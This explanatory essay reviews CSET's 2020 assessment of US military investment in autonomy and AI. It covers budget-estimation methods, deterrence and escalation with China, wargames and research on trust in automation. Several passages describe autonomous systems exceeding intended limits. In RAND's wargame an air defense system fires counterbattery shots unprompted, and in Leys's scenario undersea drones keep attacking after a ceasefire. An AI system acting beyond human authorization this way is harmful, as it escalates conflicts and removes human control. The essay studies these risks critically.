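# CSET's 2020 Strategic Assessment of US Military Investment in Autonomy and AI

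## What did the report examine, and what evidence does it rest on?

The US Department of Defense funds research on artificial intelligence and on machines that can operate with little human control, and it expects the results to change how American forces fight. In October 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published two linked studies of this research. One was *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI: A Strategic Assessment*, by Margarita Konaev, Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk, Tina Huang and Ilya Rahkovsky. The authors examined how the research could affect three American aims: deterrence (dissuading an adversary from acting by making the expected consequences too severe), effectiveness in military operations, and cooperation with allies. They illustrated their answer with a short case on the South China Sea.

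Konaev, the lead author, is a political scientist who works on military uses of AI and on Russian military innovation, according to CSET. The report is meant for policymakers. In a short summary of both studies, Konaev and colleagues argued that policymakers need to know where the money goes to oversee the spending and check that it serves wider strategy. Many of the recommendations are for the Pentagon, including its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it set up in 2018 to bring AI into use faster.

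The strategic assessment builds on a companion study by the same five people, *A Budgetary Assessment* (2020), which covers what the Pentagon was researching and at what cost. The strategic assessment examines what those results could mean in a crisis or a war. Its budget figures and program examples come from the companion study's dataset, so any weakness in that dataset affects both reports. CSET later replaced the first version of the companion study with an updated one.

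### Terms the Pentagon had not settled

Autonomy, broadly, is a system's ability to carry out a task or choose among actions with little or no human input. Official definitions differ on how much choosing is required, and Konaev and colleagues collected several of them in an appendix without picking one. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, offered two. In 2012 the Board counted a system as autonomous if it acted automatically, or governed itself, within programmed limits. By 2016 the system also had to develop its own courses of action and select among them, using its understanding of the world and of the situation. A gun that fires at anything matching a preset radar profile meets the 2012 definition but arguably not the later one.

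The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy described AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or drawing conclusions. Congress listed five definitions of AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. AI and autonomy overlap but are not the same. An old robot can follow fixed rules without learning anything, and a program that sorts satellite photographs can use machine learning without steering anything. Some specialists call sorting programs like this "autonomy at rest" to distinguish them from the "autonomy in motion" of robots and vehicles, a distinction that matters for the budget figures.

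The Pentagon defined autonomous weapons more firmly. Its 2012 Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The category includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon kept the core of this wording when it updated the directive in January 2023, as the text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the update dropped the word "human" before "operator".

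The Pentagon still lacked a consistent definition of AI after the CSET studies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed 39 Pentagon organizations and also found no consistent method of identifying or tracking AI work. The Pentagon responded in September 2023 with a memo on common terminology, which GAO accepted as meeting its recommendation.

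### From technology to strategy in three steps

The framework has three layers. Research in four technology areas (unmanned systems, information processing, decision support and targeting) gives forces new or better capabilities, which affect strategy.

Konaev and colleagues work with seven capabilities. Speed covers deciding and acting. Precision is the accurate and discriminate use of force. Coordination means getting people, units and machines to work together, ideally from one shared picture of the battlefield. Reach is the ability to operate in places that are hostile or hard to enter, such as waters within range of an adversary's missiles. Persistence is steady performance over time, as in surveillance that would wear out a human crew. The authors concede that lethality has no clear definition, and they tie it to credibility in combat as well as to killing power. Endurance is their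 own label for a force's ability to withstand attack and hard conditions until the mission is done, through protection, supply and maintenance.

The other six appear, with variations, in earlier writing on military autonomy. Some analysts also list mass, meaning large numbers, especially for drone swarms, but the CSET report does not. By adding endurance, the report includes repair schedules and supply trucks in its argument about strategy, while the usual lists favor speed and striking power.

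The report then matches each capability with the strategic effects it could influence. Interoperability, in the last column, is the ability of allied forces to exchange information and services and operate together.

| Capability | Deterrence | Military effectiveness | Interoperability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | linked | – | linked |
| Precision | – | linked | – |
| Coordination | – | linked | linked |
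| Reach | linked | – | – |
| Persistence | linked | – | – |
| Lethality | linked | – | – |
| Endurance | – | linked | linked |

"Linked" here means only that a connection exists and is worth discussing, whether it is good or bad for the United States. For example, coordination and speed are both linked to interoperability. Coordination is mostly a benefit, since AI could help allied forces build a common picture, but speed is a danger because working together gets harder if American forces move at machine speed and their allies cannot.

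A dash in the table also doesn't necessarily mean that a link is absent. Speed has a dash under military effectiveness, yet the authors write that processing information at machine speed helps the conduct of operations. They state elsewhere that American forces need an advantage in all seven capabilities to operate effectively, which would put an entry in every row of the middle column. They present the table as a set of key examples, and it is more useful as a guide to what they emphasize than as a finding about which links exist.

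The authors argue for the links in their table from strategic studies, military doctrine and other people's experiments and wargames, but they did not measure them. For example, the Army had a research project called Autonomous Ground Resupply. Automating part of the supply run should let a unit keep going longer with fewer soldiers exposed on the road (endurance), and a unit that keeps going longer should fight better (effectiveness). Each step is plausible, but the authors don't estimate how much automation would add to endurance, or endurance to effectiveness, and the Army's project description only states what the Army hoped to achieve. The same is true of the other links in the table.

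### Searching the budget books

For the research programs themselves, the authors used the fiscal 2020 budget justification books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk early research. In these books, the military explains to Congress what each program will cost, how long it will run and what it is for. The authors looked only at the science and technology program, the early part of the research and development budget, which covers basic research into fundamentals, applied research toward a specific use, and advanced research that moves toward field tests.

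The books describe research at three levels. Program elements are the largest units and contain projects, which contain smaller lines of work that the authors call components. The fiscal 2020 books held 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components. Konaev and colleagues searched the descriptions at every level for keywords from two lists. The autonomy list includes "unmanned", "robot", "swarm" and many phrases about humans working with machines. The AI list is longer and more technical, with entries such as "neural network", "speech recognition" and "random forest", because CSET researchers first built it to find AI papers in the scientific literature. The search marked 789 components (34 percent) as related to autonomy and 287 (12 percent) as related to AI, and a component could be marked as both.

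Converting these labels into dollar amounts is harder, and the authors did it in three ways. The first was to add up the cost of the matching components. The second was to add up the full cost of the matching program elements. The third was to calculate a maximum by adding the full cost of every matching program element, the cost of matching projects in other program elements, and the cost of matching components in other projects.

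The methods give very different estimates for the Air Force. Only one of its program elements, a fund for university research, matched the AI list, and it accounts for the entire program-element estimate of $481 million. None of the fund's six components mentioned AI, so the component method counts nothing from it. The component estimate of $642 million comes entirely from work under other program elements, which the program-element method leaves out. The maximum method counts both, along with the non-AI portions of any project that matched, for a total of $1,482 million.

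| AI research, fiscal 2018–2020 (US$ millions) | Air Force | Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of matching components | 642 | 5,887 |
| Sum of matching program elements | 481 | 5,904 |
| Maximum | 1,482 | 11,564 |

The estimated total is about $5.9 billion or about $11.6 billion over three years, depending on the method. The first two totals nearly agree only by coincidence. The program-element figure is almost double the component figure for DARPA, but a little over half of it for the Navy. The authors consider the component sums closest to real spending, though probably low, because some projects' costs are not broken down by component.

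The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had the same problem when it tried to list the Pentagon's AI projects. In a separate audit of AI for weapon systems, GAO reported in February 2022 that the department's first inventory listed 685 AI projects, 602 of them funded through research and development and 83 through procurement. The inventory left out classified work and anything funded through operations and maintenance. It also gave no total cost, because budget documents do not show what share of a project's money goes to AI. This is good support for CSET's decision not to give a single number.

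### Does AI money mostly go to vehicles?

In the companion, more than two-thirds of the money for AI research also counts as money for autonomy research, but less than a third of autonomy money also counts as AI money. The overlap by component count is similar, with 198 of the 287 AI components also counted as autonomy components. The share of AI money that also counts as autonomy money is 48 percent in the Army, 67 percent in the Navy, 70 percent at DARPA and 100 percent in the Air Force.

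Konaev and colleagues inferred from this that much of the Pentagon's AI research is for drones, robots and other vehicles, and that only a small share goes to AI that doesn't control a physical machine. This worried them because cyberattacks were spreading and critical infrastructure was vulnerable, and they suggested more research on AI for cyber defense.

The keyword lists weaken the inference. The AI list contains "autonomous navigation", "autonomous system" and "autonomous vehicle". Any description that matches one of these also contains "autonomous", which is on the autonomy list, so it lands in both groups. The autonomy list also contains "algorithm" and "predictive", which appear in almost any description of machine learning. A project to sort intelligence reports with a new algorithm would count as autonomy research even though it involves no vehicle. The Air Force overlap of exactly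 100 percent therefore seems weaker evidence of Air Force priorities.

Some of the overlap is surely real, since self-steering vehicles need AI, though it is unclear how much. The authors mention robustness checks but do not report a count without the shared words or a separate count of vehicle research. Since the shared words can only increase the overlap, AI research outside vehicles was probably a larger share than the companion suggests.

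### The thin layer of basic research

Konaev and colleagues' second worry was basic research, which they regard as the source of lasting advantage over rivals. They concluded that real spending on basic AI research was much smaller than the apparent total of $7.4 billion to $9.1 billion for fiscal 2018 to 2024. About 80 percent of that total was in three program elements, one each at DARPA, the Navy and the Air Force (the university fund again), and all three also pay for a great deal of other science.

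The report illustrates the gap by comparing program totals with spending on AI components: $2.9 billion against $483 million at DARPA, and $3.4 billion against $846 million at the Navy. These pairs exaggerate the gap because the totals cover seven years and the AI figures cover three, a mismatch the authors note. Other figures in the report allow a fair comparison. For fiscal 2018 to 2020, the three program elements cost $3,157 million, while AI components in basic research, wherever they were filed, came to $1,727 million. The conclusion still holds, but the shortfall is a little under half, rather than the roughly four-fifths the program examples suggest.

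The authors also saw an opening for the United States to gain ground in basic science, because earlier CSET work had suggested that Chinese public spending on AI research leaned toward applied work and experimental development.

### What the data leave out

The program descriptions in these documents are short, and each service writes them in its own style. Program managers also knew that AI was in fashion, so they could mention it in a program where it played a minor part, and the search would count that program. The strategic assessment also borrows the findings that few programs mention trust and few mention safety, but managers may leave out work that is under way because the descriptions are so short.

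The choice of budget lines also limits the evidence. The science and technology program stops before later-stage development and includes no procurement, so a weapon that the Navy was already buying, or testing as a full prototype, could be missing. This was a defensible choice for 2020, given that GAO still found most AI for warfighting in development two years later. But because the dataset records the Pentagon's research goals, it is a poor guide to what US forces could already do.

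Konaev and colleagues were "moderately confident" in their sums and advised readers to treat them as "an indicator of priorities rather than purely in financial terms". Under all three methods, the total for research labeled autonomy is at least roughly twice the total for research labeled AI. The ranking within AI research is a less reliable indicator, because basic research comes first when one adds up program elements but applied research does when one adds up components.

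## Does military AI deter China or make escalation more likely?

Konaev and colleagues think military AI could both deter China and make escalation more likely. Each of the four capabilities they link to deterrence (speed, lethality, reach and persistence) could discourage an attack, but could also cause a crisis to escalate. Much depends on what the other side sees and believes, which American budget documents cannot show.

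### The case for deterrence

A force that lets machines process information, choose targets and respond can act faster than one that waits for human operators. A government that expects to lose a war at that pace may decide not to start one. This deters only a government that is slower and knows it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose work the CSET report cites, warned that a country fighting at machine speed can also lose faster. Leys (2018) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that speed also increases the advantage of moving first. If both sides think they would win by striking first, faster weapons could make an attack more tempting.

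The argument about lethality depends on credibility. A threat deters only if the adversary believes that the state making it would carry it out, even when doing so is dangerous. Deterrence theorists have therefore looked for commitments that leaders can't back out of. An autonomous weapon might provide one, because no human has to decide to fire. Konaev and colleagues cite Horowitz's 2019 article *When speed kills* for the claim that automation makes reprisal seem certain and that adversaries are therefore likely to back down.

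Leys described how this could work in Korea. The United States would place autonomous weapons in the South and program them to strike once enough North Korean troops crossed the border. At that moment the weapons would break contact with American commanders, so nobody could call them off. South Korea could then trust the commitment, but a computer glitch or a large military exercise might start a war.

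Replacing troops with machines can also weaken a commitment to an ally. The small American force in South Korea could not stop a mass invasion alone, but it reassures the South because, as the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued, the deaths of those soldiers would all but force Washington to respond. The loss of robots would put much less pressure on an American president.

Reach and persistence support deterrence more simply. Drones that can stay in hostile waters or airspace for long periods may spot preparations for an attack, which makes surprise harder. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that software that detects a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But there are few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the software on simulated data, and an adversary might trick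 it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of an American attack was false, but an officer who trusted the software more might have believed it.

Much of the warning process is already automated. In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, Ariga (2026) notes that news of a missile launch over Korea would probably pass through automated processing and several networks before a human decision-maker saw it. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives attackers another place to interfere.

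### A threat that outsiders can't check

The CSET report's main objection is that an adversary can't tell how much autonomy a weapon is using. At least 50 weapon systems worldwide can engage targets without direct human involvement, mostly to protect ships, vehicles and bases from incoming fire. Some have several modes. For example, a crew can switch Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defense system, between semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous operation. When an engagement lasts seconds, a supervisor may have no time to step in, which makes supervised operation nearly the same as fully autonomous operation. Konaev and colleagues conclude that distrustful rivals may not believe a threat of autonomous reprisal.

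The ability to switch modes also undermines the threat of automatic reprisal. Leaders want to be able to stop a weapon that is about to make a mistake, but if they can, reprisal isn't automatic and the threat depends on their resolve, as it would with a crewed weapon. Harvard's Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and it expects senior US policymakers to limit the use of autonomous weapons there because of the escalation risk. If Chinese planners expect the same, threatening automatic reprisal would add little deterrence against a blockade.

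### RAND's wargame

As evidence that machine speed can cause escalation, the CSET report cites a wargame from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon. In the scenario, China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

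Konaev and colleagues describe how the American and Japanese players linked their air defenses and made them fully autonomous to show China their resolve. North Korea then unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan. The autonomous system engaged the missile and also launched counterbattery fire against North Korea, targeting the source of the attack. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although neither side meant it to.

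The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published a longer account in December 2020. It leaves out the North Korean missile and follows the conflict with China:

- The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defenses on fully autonomous. China just watched.
- China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and it failed.
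- China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed American and Japanese aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
- The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
- China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which took casualties and withdrew.

In this account, China imposed a blockade despite seeing the autonomous defenses on display, which counts against the idea that automation makes threats more convincing. The fighting that followed had less to do with machine speed than with the Americans misunderstanding a move that an AI had chosen and, possibly, China thinking that attacking uncrewed targets was low-risk. The side that had mostly kept humans in charge decided to sink a submarine with people aboard. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy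 each other without anyone caring much, but the first human deaths made it "a different game".

RAND's advice is also more mixed than the North Korean episode suggests. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies and adversaries may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely when humans make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and humans face the danger. The United States and Japan used the safer arrangement, but it let China decide when to escalate.

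A single game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen. The result depended on who was playing. No country had large forces of autonomous weapons in 2020, so the game tested people's assumptions about these weapons more than the weapons themselves. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

Later games with AI in the role of national leaders have produced different results. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced both a human and an AI version of the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The team backed down against the humans, who seemed more willing to act aggressively. But against the AI, which had signaled that its goal was to minimize confrontation, the team attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan controls near the Chinese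 coast. The AI's caution may have weakened deterrence. However, the China team was made up of Americans, and the AI models are now dated.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected more escalation, and they think its causes in AI are still unknown. Their result doesn't overturn RAND's, since a model playing a president differs from an air defense system that fires by itself, but it makes it harder to generalize that AI escalates.

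### Can drones find missile submarines?

A nuclear-armed state deters a first strike by ensuring that it could still retaliate. Submarines with ballistic missiles are the part of an arsenal most likely to survive, because they are hard to find. Some analysts worry that undersea drones could locate these submarines and follow them for weeks or months. A government that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

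Konaev and colleagues thought such claims were probably overstated. They relied on a 2019 RAND survey of 178 undersea and 89 surface uncrewed vehicles. Most were small or medium-sized, with fairly low speed and endurance. Their most common specifically military job was dealing with mines. Most of the vehicles for antisubmarine warfare and security could only detect and identify targets, and following a submarine across an ocean requires much more than that.

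The survey is old, but the main obstacles remained in 2026. Horowitz argues that a tracking drone has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but its small size, limited power and poor underwater communications make it hard to follow a submarine in real time. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but even there, tracking them would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. The Atlantic Council found similar limits in Aquatic Tiger, a wargame about a conflict over Taiwan. Long-range undersea drones were slow and couldn't communicate well enough to take new orders immediately or constantly share what they had found.

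Horowitz adds that drones might find mobile missile launchers on land more easily, but an attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country and hit them all before they moved.

So the CSET report seems to have been right about the technology. This is only partly reassuring, because fear can destabilize a crisis even when it is mistaken. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND paper on AI and nuclear war that perceived capabilities matter "whether they exist or not". The Pentagon's public research goals could add to this fear. One Navy project in the CSET report aims to "assure undersea dominance", and the Navy's Task Force Ocean sought to use machine learning to outperform humans at tracking tasks.

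Horowitz also argues that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate is the best guide to how it will use AI. A confident state has little reason to take risks with automation, but one that fears losing its arsenal might give more authority to machines or prepare to launch on warning, which makes an accidental war more likely. The theory's weakness is a lack of data. Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, because militaries have only begun to use AI in this area.

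### A decoy in the South China Sea

The report's case study deals with conventional forces. The United States wants to protect its allies, keep sea lanes open and prevent China from dominating the region. Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the United States had no local shore bases from which to project power in Southeast Asia and depended on bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam. Drones could help make up for the distance from those bases.

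China has been making the South China Sea harder to enter. It has installed radar and signals intelligence equipment on the Spratly and Paracel islands, and it uses underwater sensors and uncrewed vessels. It has also built up long-range missiles and other weapons meant to keep hostile forces away. Since 2018 it has pushed to make its undersea drones more autonomous and to develop AI that advises submarine commanders. An American undersea drone would have to get past mines and sensors, and might reveal itself as soon as it transmitted what it had found.

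Another option is drone boats, which could clear mines, jam Chinese sensors or act as decoys, so that China wastes its weapons on cheap boats instead of expensive crewed ships. Drawing fire is useful in a war, but in a tense peacetime standoff it could start a conflict.

Suppose the Chinese side mistakes the decoy boat for a real warship. A human operator might still hold fire, perhaps to stay hidden, avoid escalation, or keep to the wider plan. An autonomous system designed to engage that type of target would shoot. The danger comes from the combination of American deception and Chinese automation, so US policy controls only part of it.

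The report also presents Leys's opposing view that autonomous systems could make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". Leys imagined an American fighter patrolling with four autonomous drones. A Chinese drone flies too close, and one of the American drones rams it to protect the pilot. Both governments are angry, but nobody has died, so there is less public pressure for revenge. The lower risk to pilots also makes leaders more willing to send patrols, which creates more chances for something to go wrong.

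Real incidents give some support to the "less dangerous" part. Leys contrasts the American outcry in January 2016, when Iran detained ten US sailors, with the muted reaction that December, when China seized a US Navy undersea drone. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* mentions a 2023 incident in which Russian pilots forced an American MQ-9 drone to crash into the Black Sea. That did not start a war either. But governments have also shown restraint after deaths. In 2001, a Chinese pilot died in a collision with a crewed American spy plane, and the two countries did not go to war.

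More importantly, the drones in these incidents were the targets. We can learn from the incidents how governments react to losing a machine, but little about how they would react if a machine killed someone. In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed targets led to human deaths within a few moves.

Leys also described a much worse case, in which an American drone attacks a Chinese air defense system after identifying its radar as hostile. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that could explain why. In the war that follows, each side knocks out much of the other's communications. A ceasefire begins, but American undersea drones don't receive the order to stop, and one of them sinks a Chinese cruiser. China breaks off negotiations. To end a war, a government has to convince its enemy that the attacks will stop, and it can't do that if it has lost contact with its weapons.

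The case study describes Chinese equipment and research, but it doesn't compare American and Chinese budgets or forces. The argument that speed deters depends on one side being faster, and the report gives no way to judge which side that would be. Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote the report, later studied the Chinese military's AI purchases with Melot and Murphy in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). By 2024, according to Breaking Defense, both countries were planning large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines for the Pacific, so any American advantage in the South China Sea may not last.

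### Talks with China and Russia

Konaev and colleagues recommended that the United States work with China and Russia on AI safety and maintain ways to communicate in a crisis, since all three want to avoid a catastrophe. The clearest result so far came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz names these four countries, but not Russia, as examples of states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

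The agreement with Xi shows that rivals can agree, but it covers a narrow set of decisions. It wouldn't apply to an air defense system that fires back at North Korea or a patrol boat that shoots at a decoy. The United States has pursued broader rules mostly with willing partners. In 2023 it introduced a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed.

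Horowitz's proposal for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement more directly addresses the problem in the South China Sea. It is modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning, so that an accident would be less likely to lead to a fight. The agreement could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents, but in spring 2026 it was still a proposal.

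Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, thinks the United States shouldn't wait for China to agree. In 2024 he ran a wargame with the Hoover Institution about a crisis in which both countries had large uncrewed forces and an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines. Existing safety rules don't suit uncrewed forces well, because some require lookouts, which an uncrewed boat can't have, and others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft.

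The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to join or broke them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its drones to follow such rules anyway. American drones would then add less to the confusion, although Chinese ones could still behave unpredictably.

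## Do autonomy and AI make US forces and coalitions more effective?

Konaev and colleagues expected AI to make American forces, which usually fight alongside allies, more effective through better coordination and greater precision and endurance. Militaries have since used AI to process targets much faster. It is less clear whether their attacks have become more precise, or whether soldiers know when to rely on the software.

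### Coordination, precision and endurance

A shared picture of the battle is hard to build because units in a large operation get information from different sensors and in different formats. Some commanders may not know where friendly troops are, and forces can fire on their own side. AI could combine the reports into one picture and suggest what to do next. One example is Multi-Domain Command and Control, an Air Force system for planning air, space, cyberspace, sea and land operations together. The Air Force wanted any sensor to be able to send data to any weapon, including an ally's.

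Precision depends on knowing what and where the target is. Surveillance aircraft and other sensors collect huge amounts of data, which AI can search quickly. DARPA had a program to improve automatic target recognition, software that detects, identifies and tracks targets in sensor data. Existing versions couldn't adapt much, so DARPA wanted software that could learn new targets quickly and keep adjusting during use. A force with more accurate weapons can use fewer of them, with smaller warheads, which should reduce harm to civilians.

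In one project to improve endurance, the Army sought software that would let uncrewed helicopters fly in formation with crewed ones, for example to deliver supplies. The Air Force had also tested software that used live sensor data from F-35 fighters to predict when a part would need replacing.

Self-driving supply trucks could expose fewer soldiers to attack but leave each remaining soldier less likely to notice when the software goes wrong. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate by RAND researchers that a convoy of uncrewed trucks following a lead truck with soldiers in it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The remaining soldiers would have more watching and deciding to do, with fewer people to share the work. Busy people are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

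### Does faster targeting make attacks more precise?

The Maven Smart System is American software that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. They also cite a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that the US military was relying on Maven in its war against Iran. Information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

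This is good evidence that Maven saves time and staff, although the account from Iran rests on early press reporting. None of these figures measures how often the targets were wrong, so they are not evidence of precision.

Accuracy also depends on how sure commanders want to be before they strike. Israel's use of two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza has been controversial. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If so, better software might not reduce mistaken strikes, because commanders could accept the same risk of error and attack more targets.

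Even accurate strikes can destroy a city if there are enough of them. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters used buildings as fighting positions. When a strike failed to kill them, they could move to another building, which became the next target. According to Konaev and colleagues, repeated precision strikes caused destruction similar to that of unguided bombs and indiscriminate artillery. Better target recognition might reduce misses, but if it also lets a force strike more often, total damage could still grow.

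Fighting also makes AI models out of date. Buildings collapse, streets become impassable, front lines move and civilians flee. A model that has learned which roads carry civilian traffic may be wrong a day later. Keeping it accurate requires collecting and checking new data, then retraining and retesting the model, which may be impossible in the field.

DARPA's adaptive software is meant to solve this problem, but it could create another. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev and colleagues cite Heather Roff and David Danks's argument that soldiers may find it hard to trust a weapon that keeps learning, because its behavior can change in ways they don't expect. Discovering such a change during combat would be dangerous.

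### Too little trust and too much

The Pentagon wants to use AI for human-machine teaming, in which people share a task with intelligent machines that act as partners as well as tools. This works only if people trust the machine about as much as its performance justifies. The military wastes a capability it has paid for when people trust the machine too little, which researchers call a trust gap. People who trust it too much make mistakes by following it.

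Konaev and colleagues worried that the Pentagon was neglecting research on trust. The word "trust" appeared in the descriptions of only 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (2 percent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (4 percent). They noted that other descriptions used words such as "reliability" and "explainability", which are related to trust but aren't the same thing.

The count shows how seldom program managers used the word in their short descriptions, but not how much the Pentagon spent on the subject or how good the work was. The Pentagon was already funding some research on trust, including experiments with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers on foot.

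Julia Wright, Jessie Chen and Shan Lakhmani published results from these experiments in 2020. People lost confidence in the robot after it made a mistake, even when it explained its reasoning, according to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*. They still rated it as less reliable after its performance improved. Some Pentagon leaders wanted to give soldiers early versions of AI systems and improve them with the soldiers' feedback, but early versions make more mistakes, and soldiers may still distrust the systems after they improve.

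Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar reaction to forecasting software. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether to tie their reward to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

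The CSET report cites this research for the claim that people prefer human forecasts to algorithmic ones. The original finding is narrower, since the aversion was strongest after people had seen the algorithm make errors. That finding suggests that soldiers may start out willing to use AI and give up on it too soon.

The best-known military example of too much trust is the Patriot, an American missile defense system. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Trusted Partners* describes the F/A-18 case. On April 2, the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot.

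Investigators partly blamed the crews' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". But the crews were young and junior, and the Army's air defense culture encouraged them to trust the system. They had too little practice telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and they feared a chemical attack. Teaching individual soldiers about automation bias would have addressed only some of these problems.

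Distrust of automated systems can be just as deadly. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Pilots have shown automation bias in experiments too. In one flight simulation with 25 pilots, an automated warning reported an engine fire although every other indicator was normal. All 25 shut the engine down. They also missed 55 percent of the other automation failures, and more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The study was small and involved older automation that followed fixed rules. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev and colleagues thought that because people can't follow newer AI's reasoning, it could worsen automation bias or make people more reluctant to use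 it.

CSET recommended research on trust in autonomy and AI under realistic military conditions, and joint studies with allies. It argued that better engineering was necessary but not enough, because people differ in age, experience and culture, and behave differently under stress.

### What later tests found

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology that the Army used in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control humans had and how many civilians died.

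Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gives the full results, measuring trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control. The highest level of precision raised it by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with none. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

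So these officers did not trust AI automatically. But Lushenko told them how each technology had turned out, and in a real war an officer has to decide whether to rely on a system before knowing how many civilians it will kill. The 2026 article also presents the results as evidence about AI that advises leaders on strategy, although the scenario described a technology used on the battlefield.

Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission.

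Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested people's behavior rather than their stated views. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, within seven or ten seconds, whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

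Participants who knew least about AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the strongest. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people rely on it more, while a lot makes them rely on it less. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure reliance on AI more than bias.

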